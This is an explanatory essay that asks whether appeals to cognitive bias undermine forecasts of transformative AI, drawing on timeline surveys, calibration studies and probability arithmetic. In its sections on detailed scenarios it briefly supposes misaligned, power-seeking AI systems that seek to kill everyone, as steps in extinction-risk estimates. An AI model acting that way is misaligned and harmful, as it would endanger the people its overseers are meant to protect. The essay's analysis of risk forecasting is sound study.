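# Cognitive Bias and Forecasts of Transformative Technology: Do Debunking Arguments Succeed?

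## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to debunk a forecast?

A transformative technology is one whose effects on human life would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers have discussed nanotechnology and biotechnology in these terms, but in 2026 most forecasts of transformative technology concern artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over nearly all intellectual work within a few years, and a number of them think human extinction could follow. Sceptics think transformation or catastrophe is unlikely or far off.

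Much of the dispute is about how fast AI systems improve and what they can do outside tests. Arguments about the technology itself are object-level arguments. But each side also tries to explain why the other believes what it does. Critics attribute the forecasts to wishful or fearful thinking, to science fiction, or to a need that religion used to meet. Believers attribute the critics' doubts to a failure to grasp how fast exponential growth is. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of how it arose. We can't judge whether such an argument succeeds until we know which belief it is about.

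### Arrival, size and outcome

Forecasts of transformation usually combine three claims: that the technology will arrive by a certain date, that its effects will be vast, and that the outcome will be good or catastrophic. A person can hold any one of these without the others. METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that some people doubt there would be dramatic economic effects even if AI systems could automate AI research itself. These people might still accept the earliest predicted dates for the technology's arrival.

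Survey answers about when human-level AI will arrive, how large AI's effects will be and whether they will be good cannot be inferred from one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports separate answers on each from AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Size was rated on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which places credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at Level 8 by 2040, 24% that it would be at Level 9 and 11% that it would be at Level 10. The last two add up to about one chance in three of effects at least as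 large as agriculture's. The superforecasters expected slightly smaller effects than the experts, but they expected human-level AI slightly earlier and were more hopeful about the outcome. Among superforecasters, 69.8% predicted a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public.

A bias, likewise, may distort one claim and leave the rest alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes an experiment in which Finucane and colleagues gave people information about a technology such as nuclear power. Those who learned something that raised their estimate of its benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, although the information had no logical bearing on risk. People seemed to judge both from a single good or bad feeling about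 the technology. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe, reports the same fault in his own early thinking, when he expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. After years of work, his view of the relative benefits had hardly changed, but he had gone from unworried to worried. Any error in his first opinion was therefore about whether AI would turn out well, rather than how large its effects would be.

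### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end and revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate in October. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives the date, and the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute also uses this term, which refers to AI of roughly human breadth but has several rival definitions.

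| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Unclear until August |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
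| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide, October | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AGI: outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) |
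| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047 | The same |

The November revision followed a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, the probability of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

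The gap between these dates and the panel's is mostly not due to definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI sets at least as high a bar for skill as the institute's AGI, though without the cap on cost, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028. The median expert on the panel gives AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered months before METR's report. Some may also exist because the AI Futures forecasters set aside the possibility that governments or companies slow the work down, while the panel's question did not. But the panel's assumption that AGI comes this century makes the gap look smaller than it is. An expert who holds both median answers gives AGI an 80% × 50%, or 40%, chance by 2050, so that expert's chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

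The remaining disagreement is about how to extrapolate, and the dates are very sensitive to it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and points out that one parameter in the larger model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. So a single contested judgement can shift the forecast by almost the whole gap between the two camps. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted in August that this was a huge weakness, and added methods that start from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

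Some dates are stated too loosely to include in the comparison. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade the forecast, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews required only that AGI do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but over a fifth of it thought AGI had already arrived, while the median expert on the institute's panel expects it in 2050.

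### Why a biased person can be right

When informed people disagree this much, each side has an incentive to look for flaws in the other's thinking, and psychologists have described many biases that either side could cite. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, unlike random error, which tends to cancel out over many judgements.

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Overconfidence is being more certain of one's beliefs than one's accuracy warrants. It is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people judged which of two causes of death was more common.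 When they put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people typically ask whether the evidence allows a conclusion they welcome, but whether it compels one they don't.

None of these faults makes a particular belief false. A bias is a tendency across many judgements, and a person who fears everything will also fear the few things that are dangerous. Yudkowsky adds that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will resemble at least one known psychological error. There are so many known biases that a critic looking for a match will find one whether or not the idea is sound. He advises looking for factual errors first, and sees little point in discussing the psychology if there are none.

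### The form of a debunking argument

Debunking arguments differ in the bias they name, but most of them have the same skeleton:

1. The belief comes from process X.
2. X does not track the truth on this matter; it would have led to the same belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. So confidence in the belief should fall.

The statement about where a belief comes from is a causal claim and needs evidence like any other, which can be hard to get. In August, for example, Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident in his dates because three methods of extrapolation, each starting from parameters he had guessed, gave nearly the same answer. A critic could reply that he had guessed with the answer already in mind. The AI Futures Project authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They also say that they tried not to look at the results while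 choosing the parameters, though Lifland did see the output of a simplified model first. The admission makes the suspicion reasonable, but it does not establish that bias produced the agreement.

Whether a process tracks the truth depends on the subject. Someone with shares in an AI company has a motive to exaggerate, but may also have seen results that outsiders have not. If a debunking argument succeeds, confidence in the belief should fall to the level the remaining evidence supports, which need not be low. Concluding that the belief is false would commit the genetic fallacy, because the argument removes support for the belief without supplying evidence against it. For example, debunking a forecast of AGI in 2027 does not show that AGI will come in 2050, or never.

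Sceptics don't need this form of argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses task data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. He calls the forecasters honest and competent, and his case depends on the quality of the data and his reading of them, not on anyone's motives.

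Philip Ball's October 2026 article for *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a debunking argument against people who believe forecasts of AI catastrophe. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Ball traces such fears to old stories about intelligent machines and to a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the AI industry has spread the myth so successfully that its own people now seem to believe it. On this argument, such stories could have flourished whether or not AI was dangerous, so the public should stop assuming that insiders know best.

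This is some reason not to accept Hubinger's figure merely because he works at Anthropic. But Ball supports the claim about origins with cultural history, which is weak evidence of how Coxon, Hubinger or Hinton came to their views. He also says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers or probabilities, and an argument about framing cannot establish what probability should replace 10%. Yudkowsky makes the same point about asteroids. A critic may call a novel about an asteroid impact apocalyptic, but estimating the annual probability of an impact requires astronomy and the historical record. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a debate in Britain in which AI doom was compared with religious apocalypse. That comparison has the same limit when someone uses it as a reason for disbelief.

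Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied the argument to the sceptical side the same month. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected slower progress than occurred. He did too, although many readers had accused him of believing the hype of AI executives. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

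He blames his habit of placing forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also blames his habit of misreading growth on a logarithmic curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and gains two points at each step reaches 12% after five steps, while one that doubles reaches 64%. Treating such growth as linear leads to a forecast of slow progress however fast progress is, so a forecast that rests on that mistake deserves less confidence.

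Todd has an advantage over Ball because he could check the forecasts against events before explaining them. His explanation is less secure than his scores, because he based it on his own mistakes, and superforecasters may have gone wrong for other reasons. It also applies only to the pace of technical progress. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd agrees they were right.

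## Do vivid scenarios and easily recalled examples push estimates up or down?

Philip Ball traces fears of AI catastrophe to old stories about intelligent machines. The availability heuristic could explain how the stories produce those fears, since decades of films have made murderous robots easy to picture. But Yudkowsky uses the same heuristic to argue that people underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody has ever seen it happen. The heuristic can push an estimate up or down, depending on which examples a person can recall.

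### Causes of death, floods and extinction

Yudkowsky summarises the classic evidence, which comes from studies of how people judge causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes killed. People knew roughly which causes were common, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic (1979) then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors closely matched the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of .85 and .89, where 1 is a perfect match.

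The correlations do not establish that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may both be drawn to dramatic deaths. Part of the pattern may also be unrelated to memory. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a general tendency to overestimate rare events and underestimate very probable ones, partly because estimates near the end of a scale have more room for error in one direction. Someone who is unsure about a cause that kills almost nobody can guess far too high but only slightly too low. This alone would not lead people to rank homicide above diabetes, so availability remains a good explanation for that mistake.

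Availability can also make people complacent. Many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Kates (1962) suggested that they don't worry about losses greater than those from the worst flood they remember. Burton and colleagues (1978) found that dams and levees made floods rarer but seemed to make people careless, and the average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky extends this to extinction. People who have seen only small disasters may assume that larger ones can't happen, and nobody remembers an extinction that would correct them. The eruption of Toba in about 73,000 BCE may have come close to causing one, but it happened long before writing.

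People have no human extinction to recall, however likely one is, so recall is a poor guide to the risk. Yudkowsky claims that people therefore underestimate it, but that claim is less secure than the findings about causes of death. Lichtenstein could check people's guesses against mortality statistics, whereas nobody has a true figure for the risk of extinction from AI. Availability is therefore a reason to distrust the public's estimates of that risk, but we can't infer from it whether they are too high or too low.

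Sceptics also have examples to recall. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated the chances of global disasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the sceptics pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted. Anyone who has lived through several waves of hype can easily recall such cases. They are also relevant evidence, so it is hard to say when recalling them is a bias. It depends on whether they are a fair sample of past technologies or only the memorable disappointments.

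According to Astral Codex Ten, the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming. They disagreed about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, where the events being forecast had never happened. The choice of examples probably matters most on these subjects, because there is no record to check it against.

### Fiction and the news

People can draw examples from fiction when history has none. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of those that make good plots. He called this good-story bias. Film-makers would rather show human heroes defeating robots in a war than humanity suddenly dying out, which may be more probable but would be dull to watch. Bostrom suggested becoming more confident in boring hypotheses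 and less confident in exciting ones.

This correction does not necessarily favour the sceptic. It lowers the probability of a robot war but could raise the overall probability of extinction, because stories in which everyone dies unnoticed are under-represented in fiction. Even if Ball is right that fiction has shaped people's expectations, it may have made people too hopeful about surviving.

It isn't clear that fiction has made AI the disaster people think of first. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI, although films about hostile machines had been popular for decades. Films may still have influenced the minority who worry about AI, and may also affect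 people who recognise the risk only when they see AI on a list.

The tournament gives another reason for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Robot films alone would not produce that pattern, but a general sense that the world is dangerous might, and so might a habit of choosing larger numbers for unlikely events.

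The news may have more influence than fiction, and much more of it is now about AI catastrophe. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, says that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about AI. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), from Scripps News, reports that people in the industry say AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. If the Observatory repeated its question today, more people would probably mention AI.

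Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such coverage in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, although they still worried more about immediate harms. This change in attitudes is not yet evidence of bias, because a headline conveys information as well as an image, and someone who learns that experts are alarmed may have good reason to become more concerned. To isolate the effect of vividness, an experimenter would need to give two groups the same facts and tell only one of them a story.

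Fiction can also push estimates down, since people often dismiss a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. But novelists choose plots to please readers, so a plot's appearance in a novel is hardly evidence for or against it. Sounding absurd is not enough to discredit a forecast either. A claim that conflicts with well-tested physics deserves doubt, but a claim may sound just as absurd only because it is unlike anything the listener has experienced and no examples come to mind. A transformative technology would be unlike almost everything people remember, so it would sound absurd in advance whether or not it was coming. It is reasonable to start from a low probability for unprecedented events, because most predictions of them fail, but the feeling of absurdity adds no further evidence.

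### Detailed scenarios

A vivid scenario usually contains many details, and each detail makes it less probable. The probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability that A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found this among professional analysts at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion gave the analysts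 a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

Yudkowsky cites an experiment that avoids the word "probable", which some critics of this research suspect people misunderstand. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Sixty-five percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be the better bet, but it has a larger share of green and looks more typical of the die.

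The same thing happens when people think about danger. Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, students offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19, those offered cover for both flights $13.90, and those offered cover for the whole trip only $7.44.

A detailed scenario of AI catastrophe, such as *AI 2027*, can seem more likely than it is. Such a scenario need not be a prediction that events will follow that exact course, and it can be useful for drawing attention to a possibility that readers had overlooked. Readers make a mistake if they consider the particular story more probable than the general outcome it illustrates.

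Detailed reassurance has the same weakness. Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that nanotechnological war is no threat because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, keep it from spreading until a defence exists, and make that defence work against every possible attack, forever. If the plan needs every part to succeed, each added part is another way for it to fail. It may still be more comforting than a vague statement that someone will probably deal with the problem.

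The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an outcome requires seven independent steps, each 90% likely. The probability that all seven happen is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

Now suppose that any one of seven independent dangers would be enough, and each is 10% likely. The probability that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, or 52%.

Whether a forecast is likely to be too high or too low depends partly on its structure. People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that depends on every one of several steps happening, and to underestimate the probability of an outcome that any one of several dangers could cause.

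| Forecast | What it requires | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct this century, by any means | At least one of many dangers | Too low |
| AI causes extinction by one particular route | Every step on that route | Too high |
| AI ends poverty and disease by 2040 | The technology arrives, works and reaches everyone | Too high |
| AI is safe because of five safeguards, all of them necessary | Every safeguard holds | Too high |
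| Something delays transformative AI for decades | At least one obstacle, such as a ban or a technical dead end | Too low |
| No technology transforms the world this century | Every candidate fails | Too high |

Optimists, pessimists and sceptics each appear to risk overconfidence in at least one row. A critic who says AI catastrophe requires a long chain of events and a believer who says it could happen in many ways may both be right, because there may be many such chains.

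The arithmetic also holds only if the events are independent, which they rarely are. If one careless company would trigger all seven dangers, they will tend to occur together, and the probability of at least one will be closer to 10% than to 52%. Similarly, if success at one step makes success at the others likelier, the probability of all seven can be well above 48%.

Even the number of steps depends on how we describe them. Astral Codex Ten divides AI extinction into three steps: human-level AI arrives by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. But as the blog points out, the third step is certain if the AI in the second is defined as the first one capable of killing everyone.

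One way to avoid the conjunction fallacy is to estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply them. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes a report in which Joe Carlsmith did this for catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. One factor was how likely AI systems are to be agentic, meaning that they pursue goals by taking actions. His final estimate was above 10%, but reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities. Multiplication prevents a story from being rated more likely than its least likely step, but the result still depends on the probability chosen for each step.

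It can also make an outcome seem too unlikely. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone who forgets this might assign 50% to each of seven steps and conclude that the outcome is 0.8% likely. If the first step is 50% likely but each later step is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the right answer is 13%.

Estimating steps separately helps to locate a disagreement. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the median rose only to 1%. Most of their doubt was apparently about what would happen after AGI arrived, so evidence that AGI would come sooner would not have changed their estimates much.

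### The wording of the question

Even experts give very different answers when a question changes slightly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the automation of all human work in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence). The other asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist largely of tasks.

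The gap remained in the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, and that the organisers still could not explain the 56-year difference. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was about 10%.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The assumption that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. People may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks. Some may have answered as if employers had to adopt the machines, although both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". This last mistake is easy to make, since even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of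 labour as requiring economic deployment.

Another of their suggestions involves availability. Before asking about all occupations, they asked when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last replaced. These questions would have brought difficult cases to mind and may have pushed the dates later. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations, which are close to their own. They may have had good reasons for this, or they may have found it easiest to picture the difficulties of work they knew well.

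Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the answers before any statistical processing. Researchers asked for a year typically put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those asked for a probability typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. Nobody knows which method is more accurate.

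Adamczewski also found that people report the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. When he combined the two questions and changed some of the statistical methods, the 50% date for the 2023 survey became 2073. Readers who see only the date for tasks, 2047, will think experts expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest, and sceptics who cite only the date for occupations, 2116, make it seem later.

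Answers to a clear question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed each of several scenarios. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" one. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid could still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it was.

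### Percentages and odds

Wording has its largest effect on estimates of human extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first gave them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, in each case by a factor of more than half a million.

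The institute changed both the format and the list of examples at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20. If so, they would need a higher percentage to express the same worry, which fits the direction of the change, but this difference seems far too small to explain all of it. The examples may have acted as anchors, or numbers that pull later estimates towards them. People who have just read about lightning and presidents will think of tiny probabilities, while people filling in a percentage may never consider anything below 1%. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested giving people the same rare events as percentages, which would help to separate the two effects.

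The percentage scale could have raised the first answer, but the examples could also have lowered the second. The difference therefore doesn't show that the public's fear of AI is an artefact of percentages, or that its real estimate is 1 in 30 million. Most people probably have no precise estimate to report. They may think extinction is possible but very unlikely, and choose whichever number seems to express that on the scale they are given.

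There is also a reason to distrust extremely low numbers. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an argument for a tiny probability gives the right figure only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million therefore has to be extremely sure of their reasoning. But the risk may be small even if the argument for a tiny one is flawed, so this doesn't show that 2% is the right estimate.

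The experiment covered only the public. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply or divide an estimate by several hundred. Experts disagree enough for an effect of that size to be possible. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows AI experts' answers about the chance of extinction within five years, which ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

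## How overconfident have technology forecasters been, and in which direction have they erred?

Some AI experts' estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of ten billion, so at least some of them must have judged the evidence badly and be far too sure of their answers. We can't tell from the spread which ones, or whether forecasters usually expect too much or too little from technology. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in experiments by asking questions whose answers they could look up. To learn which way technology forecasters err, we need records of what they predicted and what then happened.

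### How narrow people's ranges are

In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people to estimate quantities like the number of eggs produced in the United States. For each quantity, people gave one figure they were 99% sure was too low and another they were 99% sure was too high, which together form a 98% confidence interval. If people were well calibrated, about 20 of the 1,000 intervals would have missed the true value, but 426 did.

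Asking for wider limits hardly helped. When other people gave limits they were 99.9% sure of, 40% of the true values fell outside, and when they gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, 38% did. Training helped more. One group answered a set of questions, saw their scores and heard a long explanation of calibration. When they tried again, their misses fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% they were aiming for.

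Experts have made similar mistakes in their own fields. Hynes and Vanmarke (1976) asked seven internationally known engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and to give a range with a 50% chance of including the right answer. None of the seven ranges included it. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) studied doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. The doctors gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

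Neither result is as bad as it looks. The engineers were all predicting the same embankment, so one unusual foundation could have misled them all, and doctors may prefer a false alarm to a missed case. But Lichtenstein and colleagues (1982) reviewed 34 calibration experiments and found overconfidence in the great majority. Yudkowsky mentions a rare exception, in which 24 academics choosing between two job offers were on average 66% sure which they would take, and 23 of them took the offer they had thought more likely.

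These experiments give no reason to move a forecast earlier or later. Someone who expects AGI between 2028 and 2032, and learns that such ranges are usually too narrow, should give more probability to 2027, but also to 2060 and to AGI never arriving. A sceptic who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive this century has just as much reason to become less sure.

People tend to finish projects later than they expect, a bias known as the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students finishing a year-long thesis when they would submit it. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and seven days longer than their worst-case prediction. In a second study, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

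For this reason, an AI company's promise to deliver a system by a certain date deserves some suspicion, but an outsider's forecast of AGI deserves less. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that people are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Forecasting AGI also differs from forecasting when a student will finish a thesis, because several companies are trying to build AGI and only one of them has to succeed.

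### Published predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala expected published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to be poor, because experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart.

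Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the estimated death.

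The research group AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the database and added some missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect a much longer wait than a 70-year-old, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation as −0.017, which is practically zero.

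This counts against one specific form of wishful thinking about AI. The Maes-Garreau law may still hold for other technologies. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to an informal survey by the computer scientist Pattie Maes of people who had predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers. Uploading might save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would, so the temptation to think wishfully could be greater. But nobody kept Maes's data, so we can't check her result.

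The second explanation was that people always predict AI in about 20 years, which is soon enough to be interesting and far enough off to spare them embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else.

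That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. The "experts" were people whose predictions relied on expert authority, whether their own or someone else's, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument counted as a non-expert. A few people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

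Armstrong found differences between groups when he sorted the predictions again by occupation. 54% of AGI researchers expected AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but AI Impacts found a similar gap in predictions made since 2000, with a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

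AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already thought success was near. People also choose whether to publish a prediction. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later on average, although about half of the surveys showed little difference. This looks like a selection effect, in which the predictions we see are not a fair sample because people with surprising dates are more likely to announce them. Anyone who judges a field by its interviews and essays will probably think its researchers expect AI sooner than they do.

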